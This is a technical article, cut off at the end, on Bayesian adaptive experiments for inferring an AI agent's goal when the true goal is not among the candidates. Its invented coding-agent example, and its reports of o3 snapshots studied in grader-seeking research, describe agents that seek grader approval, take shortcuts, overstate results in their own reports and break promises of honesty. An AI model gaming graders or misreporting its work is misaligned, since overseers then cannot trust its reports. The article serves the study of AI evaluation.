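# Adaptive tests of an agent's goal when the true goal is not among the candidates

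## Background: candidate goals, informative tests and an incomplete list

An adaptive test of an agent's goal is a series of experiments in which an investigator puts the agent in a situation, records what it does, and uses the results so far to choose the next situation. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a trained AI system such as a language model. The investigator starts with a list of goals the agent might be pursuing, called the candidate set, and looks for situations in which those goals would lead to different behavior. The mathematics comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that grew out of a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. The method works well when the agent's real goal is on the list. When the real goal is missing, statisticians call the candidate set misspecified, and the same procedure can leave the investigator nearly certain of a wrong goal.

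### Why investigators infer goals from behavior

Developers choose what to reward when they train an AI system, but that choice does not determine what goal the trained system pursues. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the condition behind such cases experimental unidentifiability, in which the observed behavior is optimal under two or more reward functions that call for different behavior in some situation not yet observed. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that stays competent in new environments but pursues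 the wrong goal there.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it helps an investigator, but it has gaps. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two training snapshots from the line of OpenAI's model o3 reasoned openly about the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of the grader. Good behavior is also weak evidence of a good goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a bad goal may behave well simply because good behavior is useful to it. The remaining option is to run experiments in situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions.

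Describing an agent as having a goal doesn't assume that its network contains a separate goal module. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a model of a system's inputs and outputs that helps to predict its decisions, and makes no claim about the mechanism. Whether such descriptions predict anything has to be tested. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test for beliefs. They inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions were good enough to be useful. This result is encouraging for goals, but goals would need their own test.

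### From a goal to a set of probabilities

Here, a candidate goal is a hypothesis about what the agent pursues, stated precisely enough to give a probability for each behavior in each test situation. For example, "it wants to please people" qualifies only if it comes with the probability that an agent with that goal would flatter, refuse or lie in a given test.

The usual bridge from goal to probability is the Boltzmann formula. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to infer an agent's reward from its actions. If $Q_g(x,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $x$ for an agent with goal $g$, then

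$$P(a \mid g, x) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(x,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(x,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to pursuing the goal perfectly. If there are only two actions and the agent picks the first with probability 0.9, then $\beta$ times the difference in their values is $\ln 9$, about 2.2.

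The formula is an assumption about the agent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that every method of this kind must assume some relation between reward and behavior, and that most of the literature uses one of three. A candidate can therefore be wrong because it names the wrong goal, or because its formula incorrectly predicts how an agent with the right goal would act.

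### A coding agent with a goal nobody listed

The following example is invented, including its probabilities. A coding agent may take a shortcut on its task. An investigator considers two candidate goals for the agent, A ("make the tests pass") and B ("do what was requested"). The agent's true goal is C ("earn the grader's approval"), which is not on the list. There are three types of situation. In type 1, only automated tests check the work. In type 2, a reviewer also looks at it. In type 3, a rater reads only the agent's own report, and the shortcut is to overstate the results.

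| Situation | Shortcut under A | Shortcut under B | Shortcut under C (unlisted) | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: automated tests only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Type 2: tests plus a reviewer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Type 3: a rater reads only the report | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 20% |

The last column gives the deployment mix, which is how often each type occurs where the investigator wants the predictions to hold. In type 1 the tests are the grader, so an agent with goal C behaves exactly like one with goal A. In type 2 the reviewer would disapprove of most shortcuts, and an agent with goal C mostly avoids them. In type 3 overstating the results passes no tests and fulfills no request, but it impresses the rater. Averaged over the deployment mix, an agent with goal A takes the shortcut 50.5% of the time, and agents with goals B and C both take it 31.5% of the time,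 so counting shortcuts in ordinary use could not distinguish B from C.

Goal C has real counterparts. Højmark and colleagues took snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned them on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of runs after training on documents that described a grader rewarding task completion, but in only 9% after documents that described a grader rewarding honesty. A model that seeks approval behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so the researchers had to describe a grader that rewards something else to tell them apart.

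### How each result changes belief

Bayes' rule turns the probabilities in the table into a running degree of belief in each candidate. If $P(g)$ is the belief in candidate $g$ before a test, and the agent shows behavior $y$ in situation $x$, the new belief is

$$P(g \mid y, x) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y \mid g, x)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,P(y \mid g', x)}.$$

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) applies the rule this way to a short list of possible goals and a sequence of observed actions. Suppose the investigator starts at 0.5 for each candidate and sees a shortcut in type 1. Belief in A becomes $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$, and a second shortcut in type 1 raises it to 0.988. A shortcut in type 3 would change nothing, since A and B both gave it a probability of 0.05. Such a shortcut should surprise anyone who believes that A or B is true. The updated beliefs don't reflect this, because the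 denominator sums over only the listed candidates, and dividing by it makes their probabilities total 1 however badly they all predicted.

To say how badly a candidate predicts, one needs a measure that does not depend on its rivals. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If behavior really follows the probabilities $p$ and a candidate predicts $q$, the divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

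the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with $q$ when $p$ is true. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. In the example, the divergence of A's predictions from the behavior of the true agent C is zero in type 1 and 1.14 nats in type 3. How well a candidate fits thus depends on where the investigator looks.

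### Choosing the next test

An investigator who only observes an agent cannot choose the situations it faces. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts this with active methods, in which the investigator chooses the environments that will reveal the most about the agent's reward. To choose, the investigator must score each possible test before seeing its result.

The most common score is the expected information gain, or EIG. It rests on Shannon entropy, $H[P] = -\sum_g P(g)\ln P(g)$, which is largest when belief is spread evenly over the candidates and zero when one candidate has all of it. The EIG of a test in situation $x$ is the entropy of belief before the test minus the entropy expected after it:

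$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[P(g)] - \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, H[P(g \mid y, x)].$$

Here $P(y \mid x) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(y \mid g, x)$ is the average of the candidates' predictions. Because the investigator does not know how the agent will behave, they weight each possible outcome by this average, which assumes that one of the candidates is true.

At equal priors, the entropy of belief in the coding example is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. After one type 1 test, belief is 0.9 to 0.1 in favor of A or B, depending on the outcome, and its entropy is 0.325 either way. The EIG is the difference, 0.368 nats. After a type 2 test, belief is 0.6 to 0.4 and its entropy is 0.673, so the EIG is 0.020. A type 3 test leaves belief at 0.5 to 0.5 whatever the agent does, so its EIG is exactly 0. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, state that, in general, the gain is zero if and only if the outcome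 and the hypothesis are independent, as they are when all the candidates predict the same behavior.

The investigator therefore tests in type 1, updates their beliefs, recomputes the scores and chooses again. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop as the traditional form of Bayesian adaptive design. The investigator plans only one test ahead. Planning the whole series at once is generally computationally intractable, and theoretical results show that planning one test at a time can come close to the best plan.

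New results change the scores in the coding example, but type 1 tests always score higher than type 2 tests while any doubt between A and B remains. After a first shortcut in type 1, for example, the EIG of another type 1 test is 0.146 nats and that of a type 2 test is 0.007. This follows from an ordering of experiments that Huan and colleagues also describe. One test is always at least as informative as another if an investigator could produce the second test's results by adding noise to the first's, without knowing which hypothesis is true. Here, reversing each type 1 result with probability 0.375 changes A's 0.9 to 0.6 and B's 0.1 to 0.4, which are the type 2 predictions.

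### Disagreement among the candidates

The same score has a second form, which makes it clearer what kind of test it favors. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rewrote it in terms of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[P(y \mid x)] - \sum_g P(g)\, H[P(y \mid g, x)].$$

A good test has an outcome that is uncertain overall but that each candidate predicts confidently. This can only happen if the candidates disagree, which is why the method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) expresses the quantity another way, as the average KL divergence of each candidate's prediction from the committee's prediction, with each candidate weighted by current belief.

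Both terms matter, because a rule that only selected for uncertain outcomes could not choose between types 1 and 2. The overall prediction in both is an even chance of a shortcut, although type 1 carries about eighteen times the information. Bajgar and colleagues found that a rule of this sort failed in a grid world where the task was to infer the unknown penalties for mud, water and lava from an expert's movements. One cell was a "jail" that nobody could leave. Every action there had the same effect, so the expert's choices were perfectly random under every candidate reward. A rule that selected for the least predictable actions chose the jail for every demonstration, and so gained no information about the penalties. EIG did better than this rule, random choice and the other baselines.

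Query by committee is an older method based on the same idea as EIG. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained a committee of learners on the same data and chose the next query by a "principle of maximal disagreement". Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analyzed the simplest version, in which the learner draws two hypotheses at random from those still consistent with the data and asks for the answer only if their predictions differ. Houlsby and colleagues object that a bare vote ignores each member's confidence. If A and B each voted for the more likely behavior, they would split one against one in both type 1 and type 2.

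Freund and colleagues also found a weakness in information gain that has nothing to do with votes. Suppose a learner must locate two unknown thresholds, each relevant to half of the cases. Each query that halves the uncertainty about the first threshold gains one bit of information, the maximum possible. A learner can therefore spend every query on the first threshold and gain the maximum each time, while its errors about the second never decrease. This can happen because information gain alone doesn't account for how often each kind of case occurs. Query by committee avoids the problem by selecting its queries from a random stream of naturally occurring cases. EIG in the coding example has no such stream, and every test goes to a type that makes up 5% of deployment.

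### Three views of an incomplete list

All of these calculations divide belief between A and B and leave none for anything else. Statisticians classify situations by how defensible this is, using terms that go back to a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) defines the terms as follows.

- **M-closed:** the true process is one of the models on the list, though the investigator does not know which.
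- **M-complete:** the true model exists and is not on the list. The investigator can describe a fuller model that he or she believes, but works with the list because it is easier to compute with or to explain.
- **M-open:** the true model is not on the list, and the investigator cannot write it down, for want of time, expertise, computing power or the right concept.

With C added to the list, the coding example would be M-closed. An investigator who could write out C's probabilities, but left C aside because modeling a grader's tastes is laborious, would have an M-complete problem. The hard case is the investigator to whom C has never occurred, or who suspects "something else" and cannot say how often something else would take a shortcut. There is no row to add to the table. (Usage varies a little: *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) speaks of an "M-completed"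 view, which gives up on a true model and builds a trusted reference model in its place.)

The statistician's blog post *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* calls M-closed problems, where the true model is among the candidates, rare. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) considers M-open, where it is not, the more realistic setting for economic models. The latter also reports an objection: if the investigator knows that no model on the list is true, it is hard to say what a prior probability of 0.5 for one of them means. For two candidate goals A and B, it can mean at most that they start with equal weight, not that A has an even chance of being the agent's goal.

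Huan and colleagues state that EIG over a list of candidates belongs to the M-closed view. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the approach is only as effective as the match between the model and the process that generates the data, and that cruder heuristics can do better where nobody can build an accurate model. Some of the method's successes come from settings where the match was perfect by design, such as the grid world, where the expert followed the Boltzmann formula that the learner assumed. But Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on eight standard classification datasets that were not generated from their model, and on average every rival method needed more data to reach the same accuracy. However, their classifier could represent a huge range of boundaries, while a list of two goals covers only two possibilities.

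The score also gives no sign that the true goal is missing from the list. Suppose the investigator runs the first type 1 test on an agent whose goal is C. Whatever the agent does, the entropy of belief falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, exactly as the formula predicts, because entropy measures only how belief is divided between A and B. Since an agent with goal C takes the shortcut in type 1 as often as one with goal A, nine in ten of these tests will count in favor of A.

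## Where belief settles when every candidate is wrong

As results come in, belief over a list of wrong candidates rarely stays divided. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions it ends up confined to the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. If there is only one such candidate, belief in it approaches 1, even though it is false. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin and an observer who considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The divergence is smallest for 0.6, so after enough tosses the observer is almost certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

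### Why the best-fitting candidate wins

The proof uses the law of large numbers. By Bayes' rule, each test adds one term to the logarithm of the odds between two candidates A and B:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid \text{data})}{P(B\mid \text{data})} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(y_i\mid A,x_i)}{P(y_i\mid B,x_i)}.$$

The term is positive when A gave the observed behavior a higher probability than B did. If all the tests use the same situation, the average term approaches the divergence of B's predictions from the truth minus that of A's. When A has the smaller divergence, the log-odds rise by this difference per test on average, so the odds grow exponentially and eventually outweigh the prior odds. For a whole list of candidates, Esponda and Pouzo show that the total belief in those that fit worse than the best one by at least $\rho$ nats shrinks roughly like $e^{-\rho n}$.

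This result assumes that the agent's behavior doesn't change during testing and that no candidate gives zero probability to something the agent might do. The list of candidates can be long. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models too flexible for a finite number of parameters to describe. Switching from Bayesian updating to maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate that gave the data the highest probability, doesn't help. As Esponda and Pouzo point out, White showed in 1982 that this method converges to the same best-fitting candidate.

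### The choice of tests decides which goal wins

When an investigator tests in several situations, the divergence that matters is an average over them. Let $w(x)$ be the share of tests in situation $x$, which is the design distribution, and let $p_x$ be the agent's true behavior there. Belief concentrates on the candidate $g$ that minimizes

$$\bar D_w(g) = \sum_x w(x)\, D\big(p_x \,\|\, P(\cdot\mid g,x)\big).$$

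If the true goal is on the list, its average is zero for every $w$, and no choice of tests can make another candidate fit better. If the true goal is missing, a different $w$ can produce a different winner. Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2025), in *Gibbs optimal design of experiments*, describe the same dependence for planned experiments, where a wrong model's posterior targets the parameter values with the least divergence under the chosen design. They also note that the standard score for designs makes no sense when the model is wrong, because there are no true parameter values for the investigator to learn about.

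In the coding example, the agent's true goal is C and the divergences, in nats per test, are as follows.

| Candidate | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average over the deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("make the tests pass") | 0 | 0.335 | 1.145 | 0.480 |
| B ("do what was requested") | 1.758 | 0.092 | 1.145 | 0.386 |

EIG selects a type 1 test every time, and the agent takes the shortcut in nine out of ten of these tests. Each shortcut multiplies the odds of A against B by 9, and each test without one divides them by 9, so the log-odds grow by an average of 1.76 nats per test. Ten tests with nine shortcuts bring the odds to $9^8$, about 43 million to one. The investigator sees no sign that A is wrong, because the agent took nine shortcuts in ten tests, as A predicted.

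On the deployment mix, however, B fits better than A by 0.095 nats per test. An investigator convinced of A would expect the agent to take a shortcut in 60% of type 2 situations, but it does so in only 20%. B's prediction of 40% is also wrong, but closer. In type 3, it makes no difference which candidate the investigator believes.

Rules other than EIG can also lead to A here. Type 3 tests add the same amount to both averages, so the outcome depends on the ratio of type 1 to type 2 tests. Belief settles on A if the investigator runs more than about one type 1 test for every seven of type 2. In deployment the ratio is one to fifteen, which favors B, but an investigator who divided the tests equally among the three types would also become certain of A, with the evidence for A over B growing by about 0.5 nats per test. Reweighting the results could restore the deployment ratio only if the investigator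 had run some type 2 tests. Slower updating would only delay the outcome.

A predicts type 1 behavior better than B, and odds of 43 million to one fairly summarize that evidence. But it is a mistake to treat those odds as evidence about what the agent will do in type 2 and type 3.

### When beliefs also determine the tests

In the coding example, the investigator's current belief never affects which test comes next. Usually, though, beliefs determine the next test, the test determines what kind of result can appear, and the result changes the beliefs. Economists have studied this loop mainly in firms that set prices and people who decide how hard to work. Esponda and Pouzo note that their analysis also covers rules that don't maximize a payoff, as long as the rule responds to beliefs in a suitably continuous way. Choosing the test with the highest EIG from a finite list meets that condition.

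*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gives the standard example of what can go wrong. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo work through, a seller can charge either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true averages has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, so it is not among the candidates.

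Suppose the seller charges 2 for a long time. The best-fitting line has intercept 40 and slope 3, and it predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100. So the seller switches to 10, but sells only 2 units. The lines that best fit this result predict sales of between 27 and 30 units at the low price, for revenue of up to 60, so the seller switches back. Charging either price produces evidence that the other is better, so the seller never settles. If the true line had been on the list, the price would have converged to the best price.

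Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, define what it means for such a loop to be at rest. For a single learner, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a distribution $\sigma$ over actions for which some belief $\mu$ meets two conditions:

- Every action that $\sigma$ uses is optimal given $\mu$.
- Every candidate to which $\mu$ gives weight has the smallest average KL divergence from the truth, with the average taken over $\sigma$.

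For an investigator, the actions are tests and $\sigma$ is the design distribution. If the learner's actions converge to a single action, that action must be an equilibrium. In the pricing example, no single price is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 10 in one period out of 36. At that frequency, the best-fitting line has intercept 40 and slope 10/3, so both prices appear to bring in about 67. The seller's price frequencies converge to this mixture, although the price itself keeps changing.

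The equilibrium condition alone is of little use when an investigator chooses tests by EIG. Once they are certain of a goal, every test has an EIG of zero, so every test counts as optimal. In the coding example, certainty in B with only type 2 tests is therefore an equilibrium, and so is certainty in A with only type 1 tests. But the slightest doubt makes type 1 the better choice again, and type 1 results favor A. So where belief settles depends on which tests the investigator chooses when almost certain.

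Esponda and Pouzo describe a learner who is trying to find out how able she is. The more effort she makes, the more her successes depend on her ability, but she makes less effort as she becomes surer of the answer. She also slightly underestimates how often she would succeed through luck alone. This error hardly matters while her effort is high, but as her effort falls, the unexpected successes due to luck look increasingly like a sign of high ability. Frick, Iijima and Ishii proved in 2023 that her belief converges to the highest ability among the candidates she considers, whatever her true ability is, and that even a tiny error about luck can be enough to cause this.

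### Convergence, cycles and several possible limits

In *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) worked out all the possible outcomes for a learner who has two candidates and earns a noisy payoff from each action. The log-odds drift at a rate equal to the difference between the candidates' KL divergences for the current action. Suppose the learner is nearly certain of one candidate and keeps taking the action that is best if that candidate is true. Belief can settle there if the candidate fits the results better than its rival, but otherwise it moves away again.

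Belief is sure to converge if one candidate fits at least as well as the other for every available action. Fudenberg and colleagues call such a candidate a uniform best explanation, and a true candidate always qualifies. The coding example has no such candidate, since A fits better in type 1 tests and B fits better in type 2 tests. Belief still converges there, but only because the investigator never runs a type 2 test.

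By the same reasoning, EIG can also produce cycles and multiple limits. Another invented case has candidate goals J and K and two available tests.

| Test | Shortcut under J | Shortcut under K |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline test | 1% | 30% |
| Secrecy test | 30% | 1% |

When an investigator is nearly certain of J, the EIG of a test is approximately $1-P(J)$ times $D(P_K\,\|\,P_J)$, the divergence of J's predictions from K's. That divergence is 0.78 nats in the deadline test and 0.31 in the secrecy test, so the investigator chooses the deadline test, where a single shortcut would multiply the odds of K by 30. An investigator who is nearly certain of K chooses the secrecy test because the reverse divergence, $D(P_J\,\|\,P_K)$, is larger there.

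Suppose the agent takes the shortcut 30% of the time in both tests. An investigator who favors J runs the deadline test, where the agent behaves exactly as K predicts. Once they favor K, they run the secrecy test, where the agent behaves exactly as J predicts, so their belief swings back and forth indefinitely. If the agent instead takes the shortcut 1% of the time in both tests, the test an investigator chooses strengthens the belief they already favor. For an investigator who starts with equal belief in J and K, the two tests have the same EIG. Starting with the deadline test will probably leave them certain of J, and starting with the secrecy test will probably leave them certain of K, even though the agent is the same.

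The investigator can at least notice cycling, although it does not strictly contradict the list. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that in their model every sequence of results is possible under either candidate, so a Bayesian who considers only those two never has to reject both. They also found that an interest in information can prevent belief from settling. In a variant of the pricing problem, they gave the seller a third, middle price at which both candidates predict the same profit. A seller who discounts the future heavily ends up charging the middle price forever and stops learning. A patient seller never charges it, because they keep expecting large gains from finding out which candidate is true. Neither is true, so the experiments never end. Like the patient seller, an investigator who uses EIG never chooses an uninformative test while an informative one is available.

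The case with two possible limits has a parallel in how scientists choose studies. Ellis and Spiegler (2025), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, model a researcher who needs an assumption to interpret each study, such as that schools assigned pupils to classes at random. The researcher runs a study only if the assumption seems plausible enough given current beliefs, and then updates as if it were exactly true. In most models of interest, the beliefs that can last almost always give probability 1 to a wrong answer. In one example, the researcher can choose between two assumptions, and using one of them can change beliefs in a way that favors using it again.

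With more than two candidates, general answers are harder to find. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) showed that only a restricted kind of Berk–Nash equilibrium, called uniform, can be a long-run outcome. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions converge in a class of problems where both can vary continuously and a single number summarizes the learner's beliefs. Their result does not guarantee convergence for an investigator with a short list of goals and a short list of tests.

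### Near-certainty when two goals are about equally wrong

Berk's theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data, and belief can become extreme long before it becomes reliable. The problem is worst when two candidates are equally wrong. The log-odds then have no drift in either direction, and chance alone moves them. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how often this leads to false certainty. In their simplest case a fair coin is tossed $n$ times, and an observer compares the hypotheses that the chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6, starting with equal belief in each. After $x$ heads, the odds in favor of 0.4 are

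$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{2x-n}.$$

The odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. Belief stays between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within 5 of $n/2$, however many tosses there are. But the typical distance from $n/2$ grows with the square root of $n$, so moderate beliefs become rare.

| Tosses | Chance that belief is between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|
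| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

In all other cases the observer is more than 99% sure of one of the hypotheses. The observer ends up sure of each one equally often, although the coin favors neither. If the observer kept tossing a single coin, belief would swing between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other infinitely many times, as Esponda and Pouzo explain using an example that goes back to Berk.

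When one wrong hypothesis fits only slightly better than another, the observer can still become confident in the worse one after many tosses. Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6 and must eventually win. After 1,000 tosses, 0.6 still had more than 99% of the belief in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this stayed above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. This happens because the two hypotheses are wrong in opposite directions. When the observer instead compares 0.4 with 0.42, which are both too low, 0.42 wins without this problem.

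Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists so often report probabilities near 100% for evolutionary trees, even when different analyses of the same data support different trees. They simulated DNA sequences for four species on a known tree, then analyzed them with a model that wrongly assumed every site evolves at the same rate. Every candidate was therefore wrong, and the true tree was only the least wrong. With 1,000 sites, a wrong tree received more than 99% of the belief in 3.8% of datasets. With 10,000 sites, this rose to 16.6%, so more data made false certainty more common over this range.

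Yang and Zhu argue that a good method of inference should not be so sensitive to the assumed model. They take seriously the opposing view that the method is working correctly and the user is at fault for leaving the truth off the list. But that view is of little practical use to people investigating an agent's goal, because they cannot add a goal they have not thought of.

In the coding example, A and B are also nearly tied on the deployment mix. B's advantage is only 0.095 nats per test, and the results of individual tests vary much more than that. After 50 tests drawn at random from deployment, belief would favor A about 13% of the time, even though B fits better.

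More informative tests lead to false certainty sooner. Suppose an agent takes the shortcut half the time in both type 1 and type 2 tests, so A and B are equally wrong in each. In type 2, the candidates predict 0.6 and 0.4, as in the coin problem, and after 100 tests the investigator would be more than 99% sure of one goal in 27% of cases. In type 1, the candidates predict 0.9 and 0.1, so each result moves the log-odds more than five times as far. After 100 of these tests, the investigator would be that sure in 76% of cases, and would be equally likely to choose A or B.

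## Situations in which all candidates predict the same behavior

The agreement region of a candidate set consists of the situations in which all candidates give the same probability to every behavior. For the coding agent, type 3 lies in this region, so EIG never selects a type 3 test, although the candidates' predictions are worst there. Even the better of the two candidates loses 1.14 nats per test in type 3, far more than in type 1 or type 2, and type 3 accounts for 59% of B's average loss on the deployment mix.

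### Why these tests score zero

Suppose that in situation $x$ every candidate gives behavior $y$ the same probability $q(y)$. The average of the candidates' predictions is then also $q(y)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid y, x) = \frac{P(g)\,q(y)}{q(y)} = P(g).$$

When all candidates predict the same behavior $q$, the test leaves belief unchanged whatever the agent does, so the expected information gain (EIG) is zero. The proof puts no condition on $P(g)$ and doesn't involve the agent's true behavior, so the EIG is zero for every prior, however far $q$ is from the truth.

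Committee disagreement gives the same answer. Written as an average divergence from the committee's prediction, the score is

$$\sum_g P(g)\, D\big(P(\cdot\mid g,x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

and every term is $D(q\,\|\,q)=0$. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only when all the candidates agree, and the agreement region contains exactly the tests with no EIG. Query by committee would meet type 3 in a fifth of the cases it draws, but it would skip them all, because A and B never differ there.

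The effect is almost the same when the candidates nearly agree. If B's probability in type 3 were 0.06 instead of 0.05, a type 3 test would have an EIG of about 0.00024 nats at equal priors, roughly 1/1,500 that of a type 1 test.

### How the region grows

Eliminating a candidate can enlarge but cannot shrink the set of situations in which all remaining candidates predict the same behavior, because fewer predictions have to match. When one candidate is left, the set includes every situation.

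We can see this in the coding example by adding a third wrong candidate, S ("save effort"), which predicts a shortcut half the time in types 1 and 2 and 20% of the time in type 3. Type 3 is now outside the agreement region, but at equal priors a type 3 test has an EIG of only 0.026 nats, compared with 0.245 for a type 1 test, and type 1 tests keep the higher EIG at every later stage. After 30 type 1 tests with 27 shortcuts, the odds of A against S are about 62,000 to one, and the EIG of a type 3 test has fallen to about two millionths of a nat. Yet S predicted behavior in type 3 better than the other two candidates, with a divergence of 0.38 nats against their 1.14. The investigator lost the only reason to test type 3 by discarding S for its errors in type 1.

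### Why candidates share their errors

People who write a candidate list usually start from a record of the agent's behavior and drop any goal that conflicts with it. The remaining candidates therefore predict at least roughly the same behavior in situations like those in the record.

In other situations, the candidates can predict the same behavior because the investigator relied on the same assumptions for each. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with background beliefs, as the philosopher Kyle Stanford explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. To predict 0.05 in type 3, the investigator needs both a goal and an assumption, such as that an agent gains nothing from a flattering report that leaves the work unchanged. Although A and B are different goals, the investigator used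 that assumption to derive both predictions, so both are wrong in the same way.

Whether the candidates agree also depends on what the investigator records. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two imaginary debugging agents that both pass every unit test, one by hard-coding answers to the failing cases and the other by repairing the underlying fault. An investigator could tell them apart by the size and structure of their code edits. In type 3, A and B might predict different rates of rerunning the tests before writing the report. If the investigator also recorded reruns, type 3 tests would then have a positive EIG, and anyone who ran them for that reason would also see the overstated reports.

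### Agreement that is right, wrong or impossible to test

Skipping a situation in which all the candidates predict the same behavior does no harm if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, as in type 3, even five tests could reveal the error, because they would produce three overstated reports on average, whereas A and B both predict a rate of one in twenty. A different problem is that testing cannot distinguish two goals that produce the same behavior in every test the investigator can run.

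Researchers who infer rewards from behavior call this partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. A standard example is potential shaping, which turns a reward $R$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

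where the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, $\gamma$ is its discount factor and $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. Over a whole path the added terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so its ranking of the available paths is the same under both rewards.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. An investigator's intended use is predicting behavior in deployment, where the ambiguity can matter because some rewards predict the same behavior only while the environment works in a particular way. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models of behavior can guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies once the environment's dynamics or the discount factor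 change. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some predictions about new environments hold for every reward that fits the data.

Changing the environment can also resolve the ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, which it collects when y lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations, because the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. In the paper's simulations, with rewards of up to 10, even the best of 1,300 analyses that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. But an experimenter who can build any environment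 can determine the rewards to any desired precision in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the agent's choices are noisy in a known way.

These results assume that the true reward is among the candidates. Even a class containing every possible reward on a given set of states cannot express goal C if the state descriptions leave out whether a rater will read the report. Planning for the worst case has the same limit. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the data. If A and B are the only candidates, the worst case this method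 considers in type 3 is still a 5% rate of overstated reports.

### When agreement counts as evidence

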